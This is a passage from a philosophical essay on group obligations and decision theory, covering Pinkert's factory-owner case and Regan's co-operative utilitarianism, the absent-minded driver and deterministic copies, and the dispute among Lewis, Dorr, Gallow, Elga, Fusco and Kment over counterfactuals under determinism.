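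In Dirty Hands, this would mean that you ought to kill the child. The damage to your character would be a real loss but not a breach of what is required of you overall, so the two requirements would no longer conflict.

If the requirement to be cooperative were only *pro tanto*, Pinkert could no longer guarantee that somebody is at fault whenever a group falls short without an excuse. Ann and Ben, for example, might each be able to become cooperative only through months of reflection that would ruin their businesses. The requirement might then be outweighed for both of them, and they would both pollute without either violating any requirement overall. Pinkert might say that the harm to their businesses is itself an excuse, but the excuses he has in mind are mostly forms of ignorance. He sets the *pro tanto* version aside before giving his proof, which uses the stronger requirement.

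The first objection does not apply to Jackson's view. He can say without contradiction that you did right and are a worse person for it, because a judgment about your character does not require you to do anything. The objection is a bigger problem for Zimmerman, who makes the right attitude part of the duty.

### How Ann and Ben became unwilling

The second objection of Forcehimes and Semrau is that Pinkert's case is not a problem for Act Consequentialism in the first place. They ask how the two owners came to be unwilling, and argue as follows:

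1. Either the owners became unwilling through their own agency or they did not.
2. If they did not, they are not agents in this matter, and there are no acts to condemn.
3. If they did, and either owner could have done better, Act Consequentialism condemns what that owner did.
4. If an owner became unwilling for the sake of some greater good, there is nothing to condemn.
5. The only other excuse is that the other owner was unwilling already. They cannot both have this excuse, because each would need the other to have been unwilling first.

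To illustrate the third premise, they imagine that Ann's factory will pollute tomorrow unless she pushes a button. Ann has a paralysing fear of ketchup, and today she arranges for someone to cover the button in it. She won't be able to push it tomorrow, but she acts wrongly today by arranging this. For the fourth, they imagine that Ben doesn't push his own button because he is away negotiating a ceasefire.

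The second premise looks false. People do not choose their upbringing, but someone raised to be callous still makes choices. Even if Ann would never produce cleanly, it can be true that she could, in whatever sense we normally say that people could have done what they didn't do.

The fifth premise fails too, because neither owner needs the other to have been unwilling first. Suppose Ann becomes unwilling to cooperate in 1990, and Ben does in 2000 for reasons unrelated to her. If Ann had stayed willing, Ben would still have become unwilling and polluted, and she would have polluted to save her workers' jobs. The total would have been 200 livelihoods either way, so her change in 1990 was not suboptimal. Ben's change made no difference either, because Ann was already unwilling by 2000. Act Consequentialism therefore condemns neither of them, and this reasoning is not circular.

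Forcehimes and Semrau are right that many real cases of stubbornness begin with something a person should not have done. An industry that spends years lobbying against any joint agreement, for example, is not only unwilling to cooperate but has also acted to prevent cooperation. But Pinkert needs only one case of unwillingness that did not begin with an earlier wrong act, and there seem to be many.

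### Voters who cannot help cooperating

Gruber's election case, Two Voters+, is another challenge to the link between failure and unwillingness. Vincent and Virgil would each have voted for the good candidate if the other had, so both pass Gruber's easier test of cooperativeness. Unwillingness therefore cannot explain what went wrong.

But Vincent passes because of how the machines work. Virgil can complete a vote for the good candidate only if Vincent has also pressed that candidate's button halfway. Gruber describes how Vincent might start by half-pressing the other button, find it locked, and switch. Vincent would therefore pass even if he loathed the good candidate, like the dead wire that would conduct if touched because of a device attached to it.

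Gruber adds that a voter who finds the good candidate's button stuck will press the other by an uncontrollable reflex. In the situation just described, Virgil's button is stuck while Vincent is pressing the wrong one, yet Virgil has to wait until Vincent changes his mind, so Virgil's reflex must somehow fail. The case is still coherent, since the nearest situation in which something unusual happens may have to contain a small miracle. But it doesn't describe two cooperative people who fail.

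A better test would be whether Vincent would do his part if Virgil did as much of his own part as he could alone, which is to half-press the good candidate's button. Both voters fail it, because each is uncooperative at that first stage. Even joint acts that look indivisible often have such a stage. For example, two prisoners chained at the ankle can only walk left together, but each can lean left and see whether the other follows.

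### Being unwilling to cooperate with oneself

Ann may take Ben's unwillingness as given when she decides what to do. It is less clear whether people may treat their own future unwillingness the same way. Actualists and possibilists disagree about this in the case of Professor Procrastinate, who could agree to comment on a student's paper and then write the comments, but wouldn't write them even after agreeing to.

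The possibilist position can have terrible results. Even if the student's whole future depended on not being let down, possibilists would hold that the professor ought to agree, and if she agreed but didn't write the comments, disaster would follow. A friend who knew her would surely advise her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that this is the best advice but denies that it is true. Similarly, if a contrary child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right, you should tell the child to turn left, even though the child ought to turn right. Possibilists can also say that the professor ought to decline *given* that she won't write the comments, but that her unconditional obligation is still to agree and write them.

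A different problem with actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by being bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who could kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills one person today, he will stop there. Simple actualism implies that he ought to kill somebody today.

Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept both kinds of verdict. If we consider whole courses of action, the professor ought to agree and write the comments. If we consider only her options now, she ought to decline. She cannot do both, but if she did agree and write the comments, it would no longer be true that she should have declined. The drawback is that a person who ought to do two things together may not be obliged to do each of them. The professor also still has to work out which "ought" to follow today.

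On Douglas Portmore's securitism, whether a person's future unwillingness excuses her depends on what she can secure by forming intentions now. In one version of the case, the professor would agree only as part of a plan to harm the student with a false promise, but she would write the comments if she sincerely resolved today to write them. Her future unwillingness is then no excuse, because she could remove it by making that resolution. If no resolution she could make today would last until tomorrow, she should decline. Pettit similarly holds that whether to agree to review a book depends on how much control one can realistically expect to have over one's future self.

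This seems the most reasonable way to apply the lesson of the factories to a single life. Ann can't make Ben willing by resolving that he will be, so she has to work around him. The professor has to work around herself only to the extent that her resolutions don't hold. Even then, the distinction between act and character answers the complaint that actualists let bad people off too easily. The professor is right to decline, but her unreliability is still a fault. This answer is harder to accept in the murderer's case. If no resolution of his would hold, his position resembles Dirty Hands with his own later self in place of the gunman, and many people will refuse to believe that he ought to kill anyone.

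Foreseeable unwillingness can also create obligations. Apathetic Andy, another character in the encyclopedia, could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow. But he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilists hold that he may spend the evening either way, because each is part of a course of action as good as any open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to read Singer. They are more demanding here because they require Andy to do something about his character while he still can.

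### Whether right acts must add up to the best outcome

Much of the pressure to find fault with Ann comes from the principle of moral harmony, which says that if everybody does what is right, they will together bring about the best result they could. Baum writes that consequentialists treated this principle as dogma until the second half of the twentieth century. The principle is stricter than Pinkert's demand because it concerns right *acts*.

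Baum calls Pinkert's view "Modal Virtue Consequentialism" and finds it unsatisfying, along with the other existing solutions he surveys. He wants to judge acts by their consequences without an added theory of character. His alternative, Multi-Agent Consequentialism, extends the consequentialist standard of right action to situations with several agents. The rules he considers include adding up an act's results across the different things others might do, and comparing acts by their worst results. These two rules give different verdicts in Ann's case, where the possible totals are 300 and 100 if she produces cleanly, and 100 and 200 if she pollutes. Adding them up favours clean production by 400 to 300, while comparing the worst results gives a tie at 100. Neither calculation takes account of her knowledge that Ben will pollute, so such a rule would need restricting to avoid putting her workers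 out of a job for no benefit.

Baum concludes that a consequentialist theory can guarantee harmony in a broad class of cases but must give it up in another class he considers especially important. He argues that this does not refute consequentialism. Fullhart, a philosopher at Princeton, defends a more general claim: a theory can lead its followers to results that are bad by its own standards and still be consistent, guide action and serve as a basis for criticism.

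If they are right, Ann and Ben's falling short does not by itself prove that either of them acted wrongly or has a flaw, and Pinkert loses one of his two reasons for condemning unwillingness. The argument from virtue does not depend on harmony. An owner who would let the fishers go out of business when she could save them at no cost cares too little about them, whether or not a moral theory must guarantee that somebody is to blame for the state of the river.

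## Can an agent act differently in two situations it cannot tell apart?

Pinkert wants Ann to be disposed to match Ben. If they choose at the same moment, nothing about his choice reaches her in time to affect hers.

She then has the same information whether he produces cleanly or pollutes, so any policy gives her the same act in both situations, as with Ruth and the lost letter. If she tosses a coin to decide, each act has the same probability in both. Game theorists build this into their definition of a strategy. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), an information set is a group of points in a decision problem that the decision maker cannot distinguish, and a strategy assigns one act, or one lottery over acts, to the whole set.

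Ann might still behave differently in the two situations, for instance if her coin landed differently or her hand slipped. But she would not be responding to the difference between them, so this would not amount to a disposition to match Ben.

### Ann and Ben choose at the same moment

In Pinkert's simultaneous version of the case, Ann has correctly judged from Ben's past conduct that he will pollute. Pinkert assumes that if Ben had produced cleanly instead, Ann's evidence would have been exactly the same, because the nearest world in which Ben acts differently matches ours until he decides. (Pinkert follows Lewis, who allows a "small miracle" to start such a change.) So Ann would have done what she actually does.

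Suppose her policy is to produce cleanly with probability *r*. She then matches Ben with probability *r* if he produces cleanly and 1 − *r* if he pollutes. These probabilities always add up to one, so she cannot be certain of matching him in both cases, which would require a sum of two.

Pinkert accepts that his principle requires the impossible here, so he turns to a version that uses expected consequences. On this version, Ann ought to pollute, and she ought also to be disposed to pollute even if Ben unexpectedly produced cleanly. That is a strange requirement for a virtuous person, but the alternative is worse. Ann could be disposed to produce cleanly if Ben did only by also producing cleanly when he pollutes, which would leave 100 livelihoods instead of 200. Someone who cared about the workers would not sacrifice 100 jobs to do well in a situation that never arises.

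The revised principle no longer implies that anyone is at fault when Ann and Ben both pollute. Pinkert's proof that somebody must be at fault assumed that Ann and Ben choose one after the other.

### How confident Ann has to be

Suppose Ann is unsure what Ben will do and gives probability *p* to his producing cleanly. The expected number of surviving livelihoods is:

- if she produces cleanly, 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 + 200*p*
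- if she pollutes, 100*p* + 200(1 − *p*) = 200 − 100*p*

Clean production is better when 300*p* is more than 100, so *p* must be above 1/3. When Ann went first and knew that Ben would answer pollution with pollution, she needed to be more than 50 per cent confident that he would answer clean production with clean production. She needs less confidence now because her pollution leaves only 100 livelihoods if Ben happens to produce cleanly at the same moment.

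Both owners may therefore pollute without violating Act Consequentialism if each thinks the chance that the other will be clean is 1/3 or less. Pinkert hopes to show that whenever people's beliefs lead them to a bad outcome in this way, there is either a moral failing or an excuse. The failing may be Ben's, if he is known not to care about the fishers, or Ann's, if she neglected to find out about him. If Ann reasonably but mistakenly thinks Ben is uncooperative, she has an excuse.

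This seems to leave out a case. Suppose Ann and Ben both care about the fishers, and each knows this about the other. Each would produce cleanly if confident that the other would. But each expects the other to pollute, because each knows that the other expects the same. They both pollute, so their expectations are correct. Neither is callous, negligent or mistaken, but 100 people lose livelihoods that the two could have saved together.

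The calculation with *p* treats Ben's choice as an event with a given probability. *Doing Our Best* (Hayward 2023) objects to moral guidance that only reacts to what other people are going to do. Those people are moral agents too, and what they do depends partly on what they think they ought to do. If Ann and Ben each believe they should pollute whenever the other will, that belief helps to explain why each is right to expect the other to pollute.

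Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, looks for a middle way between treating other people as forces of nature and always relying on them to cooperate. By his test, you should rely on an act, whether your own or someone else's, only if you can see to it that it will happen. Suppose you are driving behind a slow truck, and you will keep your job and your licence only if you accelerate and change lanes at the same time. It would be absurd to decide what to do with your foot by predicting what your hands will do, since a single intention can move both. Ann has no such control over Ben, so by this test she has to predict what he will do and act accordingly.

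### A driver who forgets

Even one person may be unable to coordinate two of his own acts. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

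To get home he must continue at the first exit and turn off at the second. Either act is easy, but he has the same information at both exits, so no plan can guarantee him the 4. Planning always to turn off gets him 0, and planning always to continue gets him 1.

He can improve on this by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. He then gets home two times in nine, ends up at the motel four times in nine, and takes the disastrous exit one time in three.

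He has to randomise afresh at each exit. If he tossed one coin in the bar to settle the whole trip, he would just be choosing between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with showing, in 1957, that randomising at the moment of action can beat every fixed plan only if the same information state can occur twice on one route. Ann's decision comes up only once, so randomising cannot raise her expected total, though it can protect her against being wrong about Ben. If she produces cleanly with probability 1/3, the expected total is about 167 whatever Ben does. But if she knows that he will pollute, she can get 200 by polluting.

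Suppose the driver sets out planning to continue at every exit. When he reaches one, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he would get by continuing. He has learned nothing new, since he always knew that he would come to an exit. Yet if he acts on this reasoning, he will turn off at the first exit and get 0. He has assumed that he would have continued at an earlier exit while deciding to turn off at this one, although he has the same information at both.

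Piccione and Rubinstein regard this as a real conflict between two ways of reasoning, but they also show that it disappears if we treat the driver as a series of separate selves, each deciding for one exit only. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he finds himself at an exit, the chance that it is the first is 3/5. Turning off gives him an expected 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, because his later self will follow the plan. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing therefore also gives 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, likewise see no inconsistency, though they hold that he has different things to consider in the bar and on the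 road.

### Giving Ann something to respond to

The driver could reach home every time if he tied a knot in his handkerchief at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids because the knot would give him two information states instead of one. Ann would likewise need some sign of what Ben is doing, though it could be imperfect. If one of Ben's employees phones her with a report that is right nine times out of ten whichever way Ben chooses, and she acts on it, she matches his choice with probability 0.9.

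Pinkert keeps Ann's evidence fixed when he imagines Ben producing cleanly. We could also ask what she would have done if Ben had been a cooperative person all along. His past conduct would then have been different, Ann would have noticed, and she might well have produced cleanly. She can have this disposition because the two situations give her different information. But she would be responding to the kind of person Ben is, so she would still wrongly predict his choice if he changed his mind at the last minute.

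This suggests a condition on character that Ann could meet even when she and Ben choose simultaneously. She should be ready to act well in every information state she might have been in. An owner who would pollute even with excellent evidence that the other would not pollute fails to meet this condition. But the condition is too weak to secure the best outcome, because Ann and Ben could both meet it and still both pollute if each has good evidence that the other will.

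### Exact copies

Ann and Ben can at least choose differently from each other. Exact copies may not be able to. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are two identical deterministic agents, and each knows that the other is identical. They cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff:

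| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 each | agent 0, copy 3 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 3, copy 0 | 1 each |

The two acts must be the same even though neither causes the other, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to 7 × 8. So the agents can get 2 each or 1 each, but neither can get 3.

Two copies are guaranteed to act the same way only if they have the same information and choose without randomness. If one copy sat in a room marked A and the other in a room marked B, both could follow the rule "cooperate in A, defect in B" and act differently. If each tossed a coin to decide, they would have the same probability of cooperating, but their coins could land differently. When each cooperates with probability *c*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + *c*, so they do best by cooperating for certain.

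*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a world in which two copies of an agent choose differently is no more possible than one in which 1 = 2. But it then lists three possible worlds for the absent-minded driver, including the one in which he gets home. A driver who does not randomise cannot reach that world, just as one copy cannot exploit the other. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry on the same site, points out that the driver's two choices are correlated because of his poor memory, without anyone predicting what he will do.

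It does not follow immediately that a copy should cooperate. A causal decision theorist gives some fixed probability *p* to the other's cooperating and compares 2*p* for cooperating with 2*p* + 1 for defecting, so defecting is better whatever *p* is. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the agent should instead suppose that the procedure they share gives a certain output, in which case cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. Cooperating can be better even if the copies are imperfect. If the other player does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating remains better as long as they match more than 75 per cent of the time.

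This supposition is hard to make sense of. If a deterministic procedure outputs "cooperate" on certain information, it is logically impossible for it to output "defect" on the same information, so the closest-world method fails because there is no possible world in which it defects. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles and try to evaluate each act by formally proving what follows from supposing that the procedure selects it. But anything follows from a contradiction. If a program always chooses Low, one can prove that it does not choose Medium, and hence that if it chose Medium it would get the best prize available. Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent applying the method to itself avoids this problem in an important class of cases, but they know of no satisfactory general account.

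### Regan's two arguments

Being alike is sometimes a disadvantage. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes a variant of the Whiff and Poof case in which the result is worth 4 if exactly one of them pushes his button, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If they were copies with the same information and did not randomise, they could do no better than 3. If each pushed with probability 4/5, they could expect 3.2. Regan uses the case to argue against the idea that people in symmetrical positions must always have the same obligation, since the two do best together by acting differently.

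His best-known argument concerns the original version, with 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. He calls a moral theory exclusively act-oriented if people satisfy it simply by performing the right act, such as pushing or not pushing, regardless of what they were trying to do or how they decided. He shows that no such theory can guarantee both that each person who satisfies it does as much good as he can and that, if everyone satisfies it, they produce the best result they could together:

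1. Suppose a theory of this kind guarantees that each person who satisfies it does as much good as he can.
2. If Poof does not push, Whiff gets 6 by not pushing and 0 by pushing. So Whiff can satisfy the theory only by not pushing.
3. Since the theory is concerned only with acts, not pushing is also *enough* to satisfy it.
4. The same goes for Poof when Whiff does not push. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, and they get 6 when they could have had 10.

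The argument holds even if Whiff and Poof each know exactly what the other is doing, so giving them more information would not rescue an act-oriented theory. Regan notes that one could escape the argument with a gimmick, such as requiring anyone who doesn't push to think of a higher number than the other person does. They could not both do that, so they could not both satisfy the theory without pushing. A more sensible way out is to require something of people besides their acts, as Pinkert does when he requires a disposition.

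### Co-operative Utilitarianism

Regan's own solution is that each person ought to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best consequences they can, given how the non-co-operators behave. Whiff should be ready to do his part and find out who else is willing and properly informed. He should then work out what the non-co-operators will do, identify the co-operators' best plan given that, and carry out his share. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is the only co-operator, and his best plan is not to push either. If both are co-operators, the best plan is for both to push.

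On Regan's account, people can produce the best result without co-operating. If both push because each wrongly thinks pushing serves his own interests, they get the 10 by accident. Co-operators must have a common aim and enough correct beliefs about each other.

Whiff and Poof cannot easily make sure that they recognise one another. Suppose Whiff checks that Poof is willing and has understood the situation, and then pushes. Poof, in his own last check, wrongly decides that Whiff is unreliable and does not push, so the result is 0. Adding another check only creates another opportunity for a mistake. If each had to check whether the other was making a mistake in that very check, the procedure would be circular, because what Whiff should conclude would depend on what Poof should conclude, and vice versa.

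Regan avoids this problem with a procedure that people may have to repeat. Each person starts by counting everybody as a co-operator, removes those who have made mistakes, and works out the best plan for those who remain. Before acting on it, he checks whether any of the others are repeating the process. If so, he repeats it too, in case they make a late mistake. People who follow the procedure correctly never exclude one another, and they all stop at the same point and act on the same plan. It does not matter which point this is, but Regan admits that the procedure does not explain *how* they manage to stop together.

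### Whether co-operators need to talk first

Pinkert replies that Regan's theory, though designed for people who choose simultaneously, tacitly lets them take turns. He thinks that Ann can identify Ben as a co-operator only by proposing a plan to him and asking whether he would take part. If they have no chance to talk, Regan must weaken his theory so that it does not demand the impossible, and Ann and Ben can then satisfy it while polluting. If they can talk, Pinkert's own principle works equally well. The best thing either owner can do in the conversation is agree to produce cleanly, which gives the other confidence. Since people in a conversation speak in turn, his proof applies again.

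This misreads Regan, who says explicitly that Whiff and Poof can co-operate without conferring if each is well informed and confident of the other's goodwill and understanding. He uses "identifying" a co-operator to mean only having a correct belief about who is one, however that belief was formed. Ann might know what Ben is like from living across the river from him for 20 years.

Yet Ann's beliefs depend on her information just as her acts do. If Ben lost his willingness overnight and no sign of this reached her, she would still believe he was a co-operator. She would produce cleanly and so fail to satisfy Regan's theory. In each situation she could believe and do something that would satisfy it, so Regan does not demand the impossible. But she cannot be someone who would satisfy it in both. Regan's guarantee covers everyone who satisfies the theory, including some who do so by luck.

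Regan's theory has an advantage when Ann and Ben know that they both care about the fishers but pollute because each expects the other to. Pinkert's revised principle allows them to pollute. On Regan's theory, if each knows that the other is ready to join in the best plan for the two of them, they must both act on that plan, and they can do so without communicating. Pinkert conjectures that his theory and the weakened version of Regan's succeed in exactly the same cases. Ann and Ben's case looks like a counterexample, unless the weakened version also excuses people from acting on what they already know about each other.

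Talking may also achieve less than Pinkert suggests. After Ann and Ben have agreed to produce cleanly, they still choose at the same moment, and if both break the agreement, each has made the best reply to the other's pollution. Regan infers that even keeping an agreement takes some co-operation, because people often keep one only if they expect the other side to. But here the agreement will hold if it leaves each owner more than one-third confident that the other will keep it.

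## Could you have acted differently with the same past and the same laws?

Suppose again that Omar's letter arrives, and that Ruth reads it and forgives the debt. Suppose also that determinism is true, so the state of the world long before Ruth was born, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens later. It seems obvious that if she had refused, the distant past would have been the same, and so would the laws. But together they entail that she forgives Omar, so it seems to follow that if she had refused, she would have forgiven him, which is absurd.

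Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out a puzzle of this kind as an argument from three premises, which in Ruth's case are:

1. If Ruth had refused, the distant past would still have been the same.
2. If she had refused, the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
3. If two things would each have been true had she refused, then anything they jointly entail would have been true as well.

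David Lewis rejected the second premise, Dorr rejects the first, and J. Dmitri Gallow rejects the third. None of them describes a world in which Ruth refuses with exactly the same past and laws, because there is no such world if determinism is true.

### A small miracle or a slightly different past

On Lewis's view, if Ruth had refused, history would have run exactly as it did until shortly before her decision. Then a small miracle, a local exception to one of the actual laws, would have occurred, probably somewhere in her brain. After that, the laws would have held and she would have refused.

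This fits how people ordinarily reason. If someone says that forgetting breakfast this morning would have been John's first lapse in months, they are relying on John's actual history of breakfasts. Dorr agrees that a theory of counterfactuals has to accommodate such reasoning, but thinks Lewis has to accept too much to do so.

Dorr imagines Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law that is in fact true. Frank is debating Nancy, who thinks the law has exceptions. There is no glass of water on his lectern. On Lewis's view, if somebody had put one there, the law would have had an exception, so Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. This is hard to believe. It would also let Frank console himself after doing anything foolish, since he could tell himself that his life's work would have been wrong if he hadn't done it.

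Dorr proposes instead that the laws would still have held and the past would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically. Lewis had doubted that this was possible. Small differences between deterministic worlds tend to grow, so he found it hard to see how two worlds could stay almost alike for billions of years and then diverge just as Ruth makes up her mind. Dorr answers that our best deterministic theories are continuous. If two worlds start in similar enough states, they will stay as similar as we like for as long as we like.

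Dorr can then appeal to the fact that small differences grow. Among the worlds that match ours almost perfectly until a croupier spins a roulette wheel, there should be some for every number the ball could land on. Similarly, among the worlds that match ours almost perfectly until Ruth reads the letter, there should be some in which her neurons fire differently and she refuses. Dorr supports this with an unproven conjecture from statistical mechanics, but the conjecture underlies equations that have turned out to be very accurate.

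Lewis and Dorr both have to deny that an event causes everything that would have been different without it. Otherwise, on Dorr's view, Ruth's choice would be a cause of the past, because the past would have been different had she refused. Lewis has a similar problem because his miracle has to happen a little before the choice.

One might also try to use a story like Frank's against Dorr. Suppose Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern today. On Dorr's view, she would have been wrong if somebody had put one there. But this is much less strange than Frank's case, because her claim was about that glass. A law of nature may be simple enough for someone to spend a career on, whereas the facts about the early universe that determine where a glass stands are too complicated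 for anyone to grasp, except through an indirect description like Lavinia's.

### Keeping the past and the laws, but not both together

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to keep both of the obvious claims. When we ask what a choice would cause, we should hold fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. Ruth's decision does not influence whether the laws of nature have exceptions or how the universe began. So if she had refused, there would have been no miracle, and the initial conditions would have been the same.

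Gallow avoids the absurd conclusion by evaluating counterfactuals with causal models instead of closest worlds. A model is correct only if its variables are distinct, which requires every combination of their values to be possible. One correct model contains Ruth's choice and whether there is a miracle, and another contains her choice and the initial conditions. But no correct model contains all three variables, because if the initial conditions are the same and there is no miracle, she can't refuse. Gallow's theory therefore doesn't determine whether, if she had refused, the initial conditions would have been the same *and* there would have been no miracle.

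Gallow has a separate reason for requiring variables to be distinct. Suppose a die lands on 5, which is both high and odd. A model that treated "high" and "odd" as separate causes of winning a bet could imply that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, which nothing about the die supports.

Gallow says that if Ruth had refused, the laws would have held, and that the initial conditions would have been the same. But people who ask what would have happened if she had refused usually want a whole story, and no whole story contains both. Gallow admits to not knowing how to extend the theory to the two together, but suggests that together they may not be beyond our control even if each of them is. Similarly, you can't control whether a coin lands heads or whether it lands tails, but you can make sure that it does neither by not flipping it. The analogy is imperfect. If you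 had flipped the coin, it might have landed either way, so we can't say that it would have avoided heads or that it would have avoided tails, whereas Gallow does make both claims about the laws and the initial conditions.

### A bet that looks better either way and always loses

What we hold fixed matters for choice, because CDT compares what would happen if you took each of your options. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses Betting on the Past, a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised to show this.

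You can either raise your arm or leave it down. By doing either, you accept a bet on whether the state of the universe at noon yesterday, combined with the actual laws, determines that you will leave your arm down. You are certain that determinism is true and that you have no causal influence on the past or the laws. The payoffs are:

| | The past determines that your arm stays down | The past determines that you raise your arm |
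|---|---|---|
| **Raise your arm** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Leave it down** | win $1 | lose $10 |

Raising your arm leaves you $9 better off in both columns of the table. But the past determined whichever you do, so you lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you leave it down. The other two outcomes never happen.

Let *p* be your probability that the past determined that your arm stays down. If CDT holds the past fixed, raising your arm has an expected payoff of 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and leaving it down has an expected payoff of *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. So under CDT you should raise your arm whatever *p* is, even though you know you will lose money by doing so. Under EDT you should leave your arm down, because you win $1 if you leave it down and lose $1 if you raise it.

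When causal decision theorists do badly in Newcomb's problem, their standard defence is that the million was never there for them to take. Someone who raises an arm and loses $1 could similarly say that leaving it down would have lost them $10. But leaving it down and losing $10 would have required a breach of the laws of nature, so having avoided that loss seems a weak defence of raising the arm.

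On Dorr's view of counterfactuals, CDT gets this bet right. The laws stay fixed and the past varies with your choice, so you would lose $1 by raising your arm and win $1 by leaving it down. But Kment describes a companion bet with the same prizes. You bet on whether the laws, applied to the universe's actual state at noon yesterday, determine that your arm stays down. If the laws would have been the same whatever you did, so would the answer. So CDT again advises you to raise your arm, and again you are certain to lose $1.

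Gallow's theory gives the right answer in some simpler bets. Suppose you are certain that miracles never happen, and you must choose between two bets. The first pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. The second pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take the first. On Lewis's view, though, if you take the first bet, you would have won $11 by taking the second, because taking it would have required a miracle. CDT combined with Lewis's view therefore recommends the second bet, while CDT combined with Gallow's recommends the first. But Gallow's theory also says that the past would have been the same whatever you did, so it seems to give the wrong answer in Ahmed's original bet.

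### Elga's dilemma

Adam Elga argues in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022) that the trouble does not depend on any particular theory of counterfactuals. Fusco presents and replies to Elga's proof in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023).

Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that you are 90 per cent sure is true. Let H be the claim that the universe began in one of the states from which, according to D, you will raise your arm. Now consider two separate decisions, with prizes chosen here for illustration:

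- **A bet on the laws.** If you raise your arm, you win $100 if D is true. If you leave it down, you win $100 if D is false.
- **A bet on the past.** You win $1 million if H is true, whatever you do. You get another $1,000 if you leave your arm down.

It seems that you should raise your arm in the first case, since D is very probably true. Causal decision theorists think that you should leave it down in the second, since you can't affect how the universe began and you may as well have the extra $1,000. Elga proves that no single set of probabilities can support both choices for all such prizes. A compact version of the proof goes like this:

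1. Suppose that you raise your arm. Then D can be true only if H is, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose instead that you leave it down. Then H can be true only if D is false, so H is at most as probable as D's being false.
3. Raising your arm is better in the bet on the laws only if D's being true, supposing you raise it, is more probable than D's being false, supposing you leave it down.
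4. It follows that H is more probable supposing you raise your arm than supposing you leave it down.
5. So if the prize for H is large enough compared with the $1,000, raising your arm is better in the bet on the past as well.

For example, suppose you remain 90 per cent confident of D whichever act you consider. Then H has a probability of at least 90 per cent if you raise your arm and at most 10 per cent if you leave it down. In the bet on the past, raising your arm is worth at least $900,000, and leaving it down is worth at most $101,000.

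Lewis holds the past fixed, which lets us collect the extra $1,000 but leaves us unable to justify betting on a theory of the laws that we are almost sure is true. Dorr holds the laws fixed, which lets us justify that bet but means giving up the $1,000. Dorr can still recommend taking both boxes in ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem, because a microscopic difference in the past need not change the prediction.

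### What the replies hold fixed

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT, because the proof assumes that you use the same probabilities in both decisions. As you deliberate, you become more confident about what you will do, and this can change your view of what a predictor expected. In one of Fusco's examples, a very good predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go there. If you start out 75 per cent confident that you will stay, then staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But once you are on the bus to Secaucus and more than 40 per cent confident that you will end up there, going is worth more.

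Fusco similarly argues that you could become confident of H while deciding to raise your arm in the bet on the laws, and doubtful of H while deciding to leave it down in the bet on the past. You would start from the same probabilities in both bets but act on different ones. Fusco evaluates an act by holding fixed the probability of anything you are certain the act does not causally influence. Fusco takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted otherwise.

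This neutrality is hard to maintain in the bet on the laws. If the probability of H stays fixed whichever act you consider, then your probability of winning is at most that of H if you raise your arm (by the first step of the proof) and at least that of H if you leave it down (by the second). So raising your arm never gives you a better chance of winning than leaving it down, however confident you have become that you will raise it. To justify both choices, Fusco seems to need to hold the laws fixed in one bet and the past in the other.

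Kment holds fixed the past, the laws and everything else that you are certain your decision does not affect. Often only one act is compatible with these facts, and you don't know which. Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts you can't affect. If raising your arm is compatible with the past and the laws, then they did not determine that you would leave it down, so you lose $1 by raising it. If leaving it down is compatible with them, you win $1 by leaving it down. This method also gives the right answer in the companion bet about the laws.

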